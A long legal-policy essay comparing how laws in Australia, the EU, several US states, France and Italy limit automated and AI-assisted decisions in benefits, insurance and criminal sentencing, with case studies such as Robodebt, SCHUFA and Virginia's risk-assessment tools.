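Drafters have tried several ways to exclude ordinary office software. The job clause's definition excludes it based on the technique the software uses, which also excludes a formula like Robodebt's. The New York bill instead excludes "passive computing infrastructure", meaning intermediary technology that does not influence or aid decisions. This excludes cables and servers, but the bill still covers spreadsheets because they aid decisions.

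The LOADinG Act excluded a list of office tools, but only if they did not materially affect people's rights or benefits. That condition is useful because the categories on such a list can be read broadly. The list in the act's December 2025 successor, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 501*, includes internal tools for "processing payments". An agency might have put a program that deducts a disputed debt from someone's monthly benefit in that category, but the LOADinG Act would still have covered the program because the deduction clearly affects the person's benefits. This approach was the best of the three, although New York has repealed it.

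| Program | New York's AI system | U.S. Code | Virginia's definition | New York bill's automated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging program | No | Probably not | Only if it recommends a debt to an officer | Yes |
| Points score | Probably not | Depends on how the office set the points | Yes | Yes |
| Risk model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot drafting the letter | Only if the draft influences the decision | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

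A ban could define the software it covers by what the software does in a person's case. It could include software that calculates, scores, ranks, recommends or decides the outcome for a particular person, and exclude software that only stores, sends, displays or formats information. The averaging program, the points score and the risk model would all count, and the chatbot would count only if it proposed the decision. Agencies would object that computers have calculated benefits for decades. Computers could still do so, but an official would have to confirm the income figure before refusing anyone a benefit, a check that Robodebt removed.

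### Drawing the line at discretion

A law can also avoid defining AI by classifying decisions instead. Article 22 of the GDPR refers to "automated processing", which covers both a formula and a trained model. A legislature can go further and let software of any kind make only the decisions that leave no room for judgment. Australia has debated this distinction since Robodebt.

*Automated decision making* (2026), by Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, gives examples of decisions that call for judgment. They include whether someone is a "fit and proper person", whether they have made "reasonable efforts" and whether an action is in the public interest. When a bill authorises automation, Senate committees examine whether it covers any decisions of this kind. They also look for a "fetter" on discretion, where a system rigidly applies set criteria to cases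 that an official should consider individually.

The discretion test works well for two of the three failures. Fraud usually means that someone knowingly misled the agency, and deciding that takes judgment, so the test would have barred MiDAS from making fraud findings by itself. Deciding how many hours of help a disabled person needs plainly requires evaluation, so the test would also have barred Arkansas from leaving it to an algorithm. But the test would probably have allowed the government to automate the benefit calculation in Robodebt, because the law sets a person's benefit by a formula based on their fortnightly income, and officials have no discretion to change it. The government automated the wrong calculation. Robodebt failed in how it established the facts, which the test doesn't examine.

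A legislature could add that automation may only follow rules that people wrote in advance. This would reverse New York's approach by barring the risk model and the chatbot and allowing the averaging program. The agency could publish the rules, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended for "business rules and algorithms", and independent experts could check them for mistakes. But Robodebt would also have met this requirement, which is worth having only if the agency publishes the rules and someone has the power to act on what the experts find.

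An agency can also remove discretion through its own policy. Suppose the law cuts off benefits to jobseekers who have not made reasonable efforts to find work. If the agency adopts an internal policy that fewer than 20 applications a month is not reasonable, a program only has to count applications. The agency can correctly say that the count involves no discretion, but the policy has removed the judgment that the law required about a jobseeker who was ill for two weeks. The points score raises the same issue if the law gives housing to those in "greatest need" and officials turned need into points. The Senate's concern about fettering applies to this practice, but the committees examine bills, and an agency can write such a policy years after the bill has passed.

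Someone therefore has to decide which cases involve no discretion. If the agency decides, it is judging its own program. If the courts decide, the answer comes only after somebody sues, and in Australia that took until 2019. If the legislature decides, it can also remove the distinction. FeedBagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions* quotes a 2026 bill on Australia's national disability insurance scheme that proposed to allow automation even where the decision involved "a discretion being exercised" or "a state of mind being formed", such as an official being satisfied that something is true. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that Parliament passed the bill in August, amid denials about the role of automation.

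Two weeks later the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that takes the opposite approach. She complains on her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the legal framework recommended by the Royal Commission still does not exist. The bill would prevent the automation of discretionary judgments, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass without government support. The government has asked its Attorney-General to develop its own framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

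The most workable arrangement is probably for the statute to list each decision a machine may make and require the agency to publish the rule the machine follows. The agency would then have to ask the legislature to add a decision, and jobseekers could check the published rule against the law before the agency refused anyone.

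## How much machine influence is forbidden

A law can define the covered software precisely and still leave open how much that software may contribute to a decision that a person signs. The influence threshold sets that limit, often in two or three words. An invented case helps compare the usual wordings. A benefits office uses a program that scores applications from 0 to 100 for the risk that the applicant is ineligible. An application for housing aid scores 82. An official looks at the score for a minute, opens no other document and refuses the application.

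### Five thresholds

From the weakest to the strictest, the usual wordings treat the refusal as follows:

- "Solely automated" covers decisions that software makes without a person. On the plain words the official complies, because she made the refusal herself.
- "Sole basis" concerns the grounds for the refusal instead of who issued it. The official breaches it, because she considered nothing except the score. She would probably have complied if she had also given some weight to a missing payslip. California's SB 1248 would adopt this wording, while Virginia's legislators moved away from it in their law on criminal justice.
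- "Substantial factor" covers an important contribution even where the official had other grounds. She breaches it, payslip or not. Colorado's 2024 law on AI, which regulated such software without banning it, counted a factor as substantial if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome.
- "Wholly or partly" covers any share in making the decision, however small. She breaches this too, and the only doubtful case would be a score that she saw and gave no weight.
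- A ban on any use covers software that had no effect on the result. The official breaches it by consulting the score at all.

The table adds three variations on the file.

| Threshold | Software sends the refusal itself | Official reads the score for a minute and refuses | Official studies the whole file and gives the score some weight | Official refuses without a score, then runs a program to check the letter for errors |
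|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | Breach | No breach on the plain words | No breach | No breach |
| Sole basis | Breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Substantial factor | Breach | Breach | Breach if the score could have changed the result | Probably no breach |
| Wholly or partly | Breach | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Any use | Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

### Article 22 and its exceptions

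The most influential "solely" rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has three exceptions. An organisation may let software alone make a significant decision about a person if the decision is necessary for a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if they explicitly consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result.

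For a government office, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. Someone applying for housing aid is not usually making a contract, and consent means little if the applicant could lose the aid by withholding it. But a parliament can pass a law that lets the office automate refusals. The GDPR's preamble names monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law might allow automated decisions. A legislature can therefore lift Article 22's default ban for particular types of decision, provided it adds safeguards. This is weaker than a function ban, but the government has to seek the power openly and can't just install the software.

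### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

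In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. The court found the effects significant because, according to the Wiesbaden judges, a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role".

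This partly closes the gap left by "solely". The relevant decision is now SCHUFA's calculation, in which no person takes part, so a bank cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign the refusal. The court was worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. This settles whether the article is a ban or an ordinary right, which some writers had treated as an open question.

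If an outside company calculated the 82 in the housing file, and officials refuse nearly everyone who scores above 80, the company has made an automated decision. The company needs one of the exceptions even though an official spent a minute reading the file. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment the same way, saying that people at the banks may have been involved but were following the scores.

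The court put no figure on "strongly", and a high refusal rate is an imperfect measure of influence. If officials refuse 970 of 1,000 applicants who score above 80, but would have refused 950 of them without seeing any score, the program changed about 20 outcomes. If they would have refused only 600, it changed about 370. The refusal rate is 97 percent either way. An office could tell the two situations apart by hiding the score from some officials and comparing their decisions, but the judgment does not require this. An applicant cannot work out even the refusal rate from a single refusal letter.

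It is also unclear how far the reasoning extends to an agency that does its own scoring. The court stressed that the case involved three parties and that the refused borrower would otherwise have had nobody to get an explanation from. A benefits office that calculates the score of 82 itself has the explanation, so there is less worry about circumvention. The applicant could still argue that the score is the real decision because officials follow it.

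A Dutch case against Uber offers her another argument. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how four drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after Uber's systems had flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. This approach examines the quality of the human review instead of treating the score as the decision, and it works when the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision. It also puts the burden of proof on the organisation that has the records, so the housing office would have to show that its official did more than read the score.

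### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision that sets out when such decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

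The contract change would help companies like Uber. According to Turki, researchers for the European Trade Union Institute applied it to the drivers' case and concluded that Uber could defend automated fraud detection as necessary for its contracts with drivers. The change would make little difference to a benefits office, which rarely needs the contract exception. The new structure, a list of permitted cases, could matter more to public bodies. The list may imply that everything else is forbidden, but courts would have to infer a prohibition that the Court of Justice has already stated. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities adopted a joint opinion on the package, announced in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary, they want to keep the prohibition in principle, with limited exceptions and a clearer rule on contracts.

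Article 22 has not changed yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, and in mid-November Parliament was still debating the package (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Predicting crime from a profile

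The AI Act uses "solely" differently. Article 5 bars AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The preamble's examples of such characteristics include where someone lives, how much debt they have and what type of car they own. The ban has applied since February 2025. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

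Here "solely" refers to the kind of evidence used, so the machine's share of the decision is irrelevant. If the 82 is a forecast that a man will commit burglary, based only on his address and his debts, the police would breach the Act even if a detective studied the forecast for an hour, because the Act forbids using the system at all. A signature is therefore no defence, though it might be under Article 22.

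The ban's weakness is that it depends on which data the program uses. If the program also considered a witness's report of seeing the man's car near a burglary, its maker could argue that the forecast was no longer based solely on profiling. The ban does not specify how much the extra fact must count, so vendors have a reason to add a token one. The exception is better drafted because it requires investigators to have facts linking the person to a crime before they use the software, so a forecast cannot be the first reason to suspect someone.

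### Three state laws on medical necessity

American states have tried other wordings in laws on health insurance. Insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. Texas, Arizona and California have all restricted insurers' use of software, or of advice in general, in refusing to pay.

Texas has the strictest threshold of the three. SB 815, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025, prohibits a company that carries out these reviews from letting an automated decision system make a refusal "wholly or partly". The law applies to insurance plans issued or renewed on or after January 1, 2026, and exempts administrative support and fraud detection. The state insurance commissioner may inspect a company's use of such systems at any time.

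An earlier version, the Senate committee's text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), went further. It would have barred using a system "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a refusal, which came close to a ban on any use. It would also have made insurers tell patients whether AI had helped handle their claims, which the final law does not require.

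Insurers can argue that, because legislators deleted "suggest" and "recommend" from the prohibition, software may recommend a refusal as long as a doctor makes it. A patient could answer that software can make a decision "partly" only if a person makes the rest, so the ban must cover some advice that a person adopts. The final law's definition of the software also still includes systems that "suggest, or recommend" decisions, which would be odd if the ban covered only systems that decide. A doctor who looked at a score of 82 for a minute and refused would probably breach the law. A doctor who studied the whole record and gave the score a little weight would have a fair chance of defending the refusal, although the word "partly" on its own suggests otherwise.

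Arizona moved from strict wording to looser wording. The House first approved a version of HB 2175 under which AI "may not be used to deny a claim" where the decision involved medical judgment. The final text, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), does not mention AI. Before an insurer refuses a request as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and "not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect after June 30, 2026.

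This "solely" is stronger than the one in Article 22, because it applies to what the reviewer relied on. A medical director who read only the 82 would breach it even though a person made the decision, and so would one who relied only on a recommendation from a nurse or an outside contractor, so the law avoids disputes over the definition of AI. But the director reviews "the denial", which means someone or something has already proposed one. The Arizona Legislature's earlier House version required a health professional to review the claim itself. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* notes that the state also no longer requires the responsible director to sign the written denial, although insurers must still keep an internal record of who it was.

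California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars a software tool from refusing, delaying or changing care "based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity". The words "in whole or in part" describe how far the refusal depends on medical necessity, not how much the tool contributes to the decision. Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims* described the law as a ban on relying "solely" on AI, but "solely" does not appear in the prohibition.

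The law's next sentence contains a more useful rule. Only a licensed physician or other competent professional may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who read only the tool's score would breach that rule, however much or little the score influenced the decision. The prohibition also covers delays and partial approvals. The tool may still make recommendations. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) calls such tools "decision support tools" throughout.

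So far California has relied largely on insurers' own statements to check compliance. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans* (2024) directed insurers to explain how they use AI tools, affirm that they would follow each requirement and submit their updated policies. The department can also inspect the tools, and a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime.

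These laws have little effect on government programmes. Texas exempts its Medicaid programme and several other state programmes from the chapter that SB 815 amends, with an exception in a section on health maintenance organisations, according to Counsel Stack's *Medicaid and Other State Health or Mental Health Programs*. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) describes HB 2175 as a safeguard in "commercial medical insurance". California's restrictions apply to managed care under Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, only where the state has obtained any necessary federal approvals, and in December 2024 it had not obtained them. The regulator's letter nevertheless told Medi-Cal plans to demonstrate compliance until further notice, possibly because the word "not" was left out by mistake. Texans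 with private insurance therefore have a stronger rule against machine refusals than most people with state cover.

### The drafter's dilemma

The choice of threshold seems to leave a legislature with two bad options. The argument runs like this:

1. A weak threshold allows an official to follow the software's advice as long as the official contributes something.
2. A signature after a minute's reading is a contribution, and it costs the agency almost nothing.
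3. Under a weak threshold, then, agencies will add signatures and refuse the same people as before.
4. A strict threshold forbids any refusal to which software contributed.
5. Software contributes to most refusals in a modern office, and some of its contributions protect applicants, such as a check that the official applied the right income limit.
6. Under a strict threshold, then, agencies will give up useful checks or ignore the law.

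A human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside a ban on "solely" automated decisions. The Uber judgment shows that a court can read "solely" to require a reviewer with real information and authority, and SCHUFA shows that a court can find an automated decision behind a human one. But the word "solely" does not define what counts as real human involvement, and an agency may run its system for years before a court rules.

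A drafter could instead choose a middle wording such as "substantial factor", which covers the one-minute refusal and leaves minor uses alone. But a useful check, such as a program that detects a wrong income limit, can change the outcome, so it might well be a substantial factor under Colorado's definition. Each agency would also make its own initial judgment of what is substantial.

Texas combines strict wording with exceptions. This works if the exceptions name tasks that cannot decide a case, such as finding a file or formatting a letter. Its exception for fraud detection is riskier, because a vendor could relabel the 82 as a fraud score, and Michigan's MiDAS system failed at fraud detection.

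A better exception would depend on whom the software can hurt. The law could forbid software from contributing to a refusal but allow a check that can only send the refusal back to the official. For example, after an official drafts a refusal letter, a program could flag that a family of five has a higher income limit than the one she used, and she would reconsider. Officials might come to treat the absence of a warning as approval and draft less carefully, but that is a smaller danger than showing them a score of 82 before they open the file.

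If a legislature wants to keep scores, the AI Act's order of work would help. An official would record the relevant facts and a provisional decision before seeing the score, then reconsider the case if the score pointed to a different decision. This takes more time, and officials under pressure might write a perfunctory first entry because they know the score is coming.

For benefits decisions, the wording "wholly or partly", with an exception for checks that can only help the applicant, seems the best of these options. The exception does not suit decisions such as nursing-home licences, where a wrong approval is also dangerous. California's method suits those cases better. The law would name the records an official has to consider before deciding, and would let software advise on both approval and refusal.

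## Detention, sentencing and parole

Criminal courts already have someone whose job is to decide, so a law can reserve the decision for that person without setting a threshold for AI influence. Virginia did this in 2025 for decisions on detention or release before trial, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, supervision and rehabilitation.

Under the Code of Virginia, only "the judicial officer or other person charged with making such decision" may make decisions about detention, sentencing and parole. No such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", and any use of an AI tool's recommendation or prediction is "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law". The law does not limit how heavily a judge may rely on a recommendation, although three earlier versions of the bill did.

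### How the Virginia bill changed

Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced *House Bill No. 1642* in the Virginia General Assembly in January 2025. The bill defined "human oversight" as a process in which a qualified person reviews and approves a tool's output before anyone uses it in a decision. Officials would have had to document the tool's recommendation and their reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. A defence lawyer could have used those reasons on appeal, and an inspector could have calculated the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change.

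The rule was weaker than the record it created, because it barred decisions that relied solely on a recommendation "without documented human oversight". A judge could have relied solely on the tool as long as somebody filled in the form.

The House committee's version, which the Virginia General Assembly printed two weeks later, removed this loophole by providing that AI output could not be the "sole basis" for a decision, however well an official documented it. It also extended the bill to prosecution, adjudication and the supervision of offenders. But it dropped the record requirement and, apparently by accident, left sentencing off the list of covered activities. A court might have treated sentencing as part of adjudication, but a defendant would have had to explain why the original bill named sentencing and this one did not. The new version also required only that "a human" make the final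 decision, without specifying who.

In February 2025, a Virginia Senate committee restored sentencing to HB1642 and reserved each decision for the official responsible for it. The committee's version kept a ban on decisions made "solely on the basis of" a tool's output and added the clause on challenges, but did not restore the record requirement. According to VPAP's bill tracker, *HB1642* (2025), the Senate passed this version 39 to 0 and the House 96 to 1.

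Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill in March with amendments that replaced the sentence barring decisions based "solely" on a tool's recommendation with the one requiring human involvement. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) calls this "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker", but it removed a restriction. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *HB 1642* (2025), the bill both chambers had passed, a judge who read only the tool's recommendation would have broken the law even if she made the decision herself. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), the enacted version, she probably complies.

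The replacement sentence adds almost nothing, because a judge who makes a decision is necessarily involved in it. It may even do harm by letting the state argue that the law requires only involvement. Both chambers still accepted the governor's changes on April 2 without a dissenting vote.

The governor also narrowed the clause on challenges. The earlier text allowed challenges to the use of the tool as well as to its output. The loss is small, because a defendant who objects to a score can still argue that the tool behind it is unreliable. A larger weakness predates the governor's changes. The clause preserves objections that other laws already allow but creates none, and nobody has to tell the defendant that a tool was used. The law also requires no audit, record or report, and it sets no penalty.

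Supporters described the bill as stronger than its final text. Hayes told Pope, in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, that the bill aimed at "preventing over-reliance" on AI tools. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025), from the court reporters' association that lobbied for the change, used the term "human oversight", which legislators had dropped along with its definition in January. In Pope's *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?* (2025), Ryan McDougle, the Senate's Republican leader, cited the film *Minority Report*, in which officials act on predictions, "not what the person actually did". The law does not prevent that either, because a judge may still give a longer sentence based on a prediction.

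The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1294* (2026) would add compliance checks, but only for the police. Officers would have to disclose their use of AI in police reports and certify that they had read any report that AI helped to write. Police agencies would have to keep the first AI draft for as long as the final report, with an audit trail showing who used the software and what changed afterwards. The Attorney General or a resident could sue an agency that did not comply, although a resident would first have to give it 90 days to fix the violation. The bill leaves the rules on judges' decisions unchanged. In February, a House committee postponed the bill to the next session, according to VPAP's *HB1294* (2026).

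### France and Italy

France has restricted what court decisions can be based on since its 1978 data-protection law. The rule, which appears in the second article of a draft of that law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), is that no court decision involving an assessment of human behaviour may be based on ("pour fondement") automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality.

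An amendment from the deputy Paula Forteza updated the wording in 2018. *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) bars a court decision of this kind from having automated processing as its "fondement", or basis, and other significant decisions from having it as their "seul fondement", or sole basis. "Pour fondement" could mean either "as a basis" or "as the basis", but since the drafters wrote "sole" only for other decisions, the better reading is that a court may not use such processing even as one basis among several. Under that reading, a French judge who gave a personality score some weight alongside the rest of the file would breach the rule, whereas a Virginia judge would not.

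The French rule for courts covers less software than the rule for other decisions. It applies to processing intended to evaluate aspects of someone's personality, while the other rule applies to processing intended "to predict or evaluate" personal aspects, which is much wider. The maker of a program that predicts reoffending from age and past convictions could argue that it evaluates a criminal record, not a personality. That argument would have been weaker under the 1978 wording, because such a program clearly produces a profile. The defendant could reply that nobody can predict how a person will behave without evaluating something about that person. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by using the wider phrase in both rules.

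Italy took Virginia's approach and made it more detailed. Article 15 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), a general AI law in force since October 10, 2025, reserves to the "magistrato" every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and adopting measures. The term "magistrato" includes prosecutors as well as judges. Rivacrugnola (2026), who quotes the article in the journal *Questione Giustizia*, calls this a "riserva di umanità", a reservation for human beings.

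Article 15 reserves for the judge the steps in her reasoning as well as the result. If a program concludes that a witness is unreliable and the judge adopts that conclusion without considering the testimony, she has arguably given up a reserved decision even if she chooses the sentence herself. Virginia's law would not cover this unless a court treated the finding about the witness as a separate decision "related to" adjudication.

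Two days before the Italian law took effect, the country's judicial council adopted *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), which allows AI to support some preparatory stages of a decision. AI may offer summaries, suggestions or connections between pieces of information, so long as these accompany the judge's reasoning "without determining its outcomes". The principle is sensible, but a suggestion can determine an outcome without the judge noticing. In *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all'IA nel cd. "dominio Giustizia"*, Galgani (2026) analyses the law's effect on criminal trials and finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it.

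### Why risk scores survive

Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 American states that used software at sentencing to estimate whether a defendant would offend again, and at least seven more where some counties did (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019). Most of these tools add up points for facts such as age and past convictions. None of them formally imposes a sentence, so a law that reserves the sentence for a judge does not bar them.

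State supreme courts had already approved this arrangement. In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court left it to trial judges to give risk scores "appropriate weight". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a widely used risk assessment program, was imperfect, but allowed judges to consider its scores if they exercised discretion in each case. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) points out that both rulings depended on judges' discretion. A reserved-decision law like Virginia's puts the same condition into statute. It forbids a court to let COMPAS decide a sentence, which the Wisconsin court had not allowed either.

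In *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), a risk score had raised the sentence that Virginia's guidelines recommended for Brooks. The trial judge preferred the higher recommendation to a shorter one calculated without the score. The law allowed any sentence from two to ten years. Virginia's appeal court held that the judge had properly exercised discretion and did not examine how much the score had influenced the sentence. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes the human role in such cases as an "automatic shield" against later claims of unfairness.

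Brooks would probably lose again today. The judge made the decision, and the clause on challenges would let Brooks object, as he did in 2004, but would give the court no new reason to agree with him. Even the deleted ban on relying "solely" on a tool would not have helped him much, because a trial judge has heard the rest of the case and can nearly always point to another factor that mattered.

Legislators also have reasons to keep the scores. Virginia's General Assembly asked for the tool for nonviolent offenders after a 1994 reform abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to alternatives such as probation, and the score was supposed to identify the safest quarter. A complete ban on such scores would have ended a program meant to keep people out of prison. A 2026 text from the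 General Assembly proposes a study of discretionary parole that would include recommendations for "a risk assessment tool framework".

### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

Stevenson and Doleac studied two sentencing tools. One, used statewide from July 2002, was for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and, if the total fell below a cutoff, ticked a box on the cover page recommending an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. The other, used from July 2001, was for sex offenders, and a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Judges could ignore either recommendation.

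Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of a recommendation by comparing defendants just below a cutoff with defendants just above it. The two groups were similar in age, record and offence, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff could be attributed to the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer.

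Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison in only 44 percent of the cases that had one, so they often used their own judgment. But a comparison of defendants on either side of the cutoff score shows that the recommendation still changed the result for some people. Out of every 100 nonviolent defendants just above the cutoff, about six went to jail or prison who would have avoided it with a slightly lower score.

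Nobody can tell in which six cases the score tipped the balance, so a law that barred courts from giving a score substantial weight would be very hard to enforce on appeal. Each defendant would have to prove that the score had changed the outcome of their own case. Researchers could find the effect only because the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, which designed the tools, keeps the worksheets and sentences for every felony case. Section 19.2-11.14 doesn't require such records, and it applies equally to bail, probation and parole decisions.

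The study also compared sentencing before and after the tools arrived, using offenders who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes over time. The nonviolent tool did not reduce the overall use of jail and prison. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. Reoffending did not fall, and the main estimate was an increase of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

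Virginia's tool for nonviolent offenders could either recommend leniency or make no recommendation, but judges and prosecutors seem to have treated an empty box as a reason for a harsher sentence. An exemption for software that can only help the person concerned, which looks attractive for benefits, could therefore allow tools that harm some people. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended sentencing range, but after it was introduced, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated. Several judges told researchers that a low score gave them cover if an offender they had treated leniently committed another crime.

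Making a provisional decision before seeing the score would help benefits officials. It would also reduce the harm from an empty box in sentencing, provided the judge could then lower the sentence but not raise it. That would not be enough for the roughly 88 percent of Virginia felony convictions in the study that came from guilty pleas, because prosecutors and defence lawyers can see the score while they negotiate and often agree on a specific sentence that the judge only has to approve. The law treats the judge as the decision-maker, but the score may have influenced the sentence weeks earlier, in the prosecutor's office. A rule about when the judge sees the score would therefore have to apply to the prosecutor too.

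People disagree about whether judges should have followed the scores more closely, partly because the purposes of a sentence conflict. Being under 30 added 13 points to the nonviolent score, while five or more previous jail or prison terms added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they often kept young defendants out of prison despite high scores. Even so, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised this to 15 percentage points. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also estimate that it would have reduced incarceration overall. Judges gave up some of that reduction to protect young defendants, which required a judgment about fairness that could not be based on the score.

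Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the nonviolent tool changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. In the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, disparities grew. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores. A law that protects judges' freedom to disagree with a machine also allows this unequal leniency.

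Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to such tools, reports that Virginia's judges varied widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and their understanding of it. But the scores were still in use in the year to June 2025, just before the new law took effect, when judges gave an alternative to 49 percent of the people for whom the tools recommended one.

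### A sentence drafted by a language model

Suppose a Virginia judge has to sentence a man for theft. She gives a chatbot the trial record, the sentencing report and the guidelines, and asks it for a sentence and the reasons for it. It drafts four paragraphs proposing 18 months in prison. She reads through the draft, corrects a date and reads it aloud in court. The man's lawyer does not know she used a chatbot.

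| Text | Judge reads only the draft | Judge studies the file, then adopts the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, as introduced | No breach if she documents her review | No breach if she documents her review |
| Virginia, House version | Unclear, because the list omits sentencing | Probably no breach |
| Virginia, as passed before the governor's changes | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Virginia, as enacted | Probably no breach | No breach |
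| France | Breach only if the chatbot's task was to evaluate his personality | Same |
| Italy | Probably a breach | Depends on whether she weighed the evidence herself |

The man's best argument under the enacted Virginia law is that a judge who adopts a draft she has not checked is announcing a decision she did not make. The state would reply that judges have long signed orders drafted by lawyers and opinions drafted by law clerks, and that nobody thinks the clerk made the decision. That comparison is fair when the judge tells a clerk what she has decided and asks for a draft, but it is much weaker here because the chatbot proposed the 18 months before she had formed a view. Still, the law requires only that the judge make the decision and sets no standard for how, so a court would probably accept her signature.

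France's rule is hard to apply to this case because it covers software "intended" (*destiné*) to evaluate personality, and a general chatbot is not. But the judge asked for reasons that would naturally include judgments about personality, and the draft might describe the man as impulsive and unlikely to reform. The outcome could depend on whether a court looks at the purpose of the company that built the chatbot or of the judge who used it. The judge's purpose is the more sensible test, since otherwise a court could avoid the rule by using general software instead of a specialised program.

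Italy's law is the most useful to the defendant. The chatbot selected the relevant facts, rated their seriousness and applied the guidelines, and Article 15 reserves all three tasks for the judge. If the judge read only the chatbot's draft, she gave up every step of the decision. If she studied the file first and found that the draft matched her own view, she probably complied. The document she issued would be the same either way, so the defendant would have no way to tell whether she had complied.

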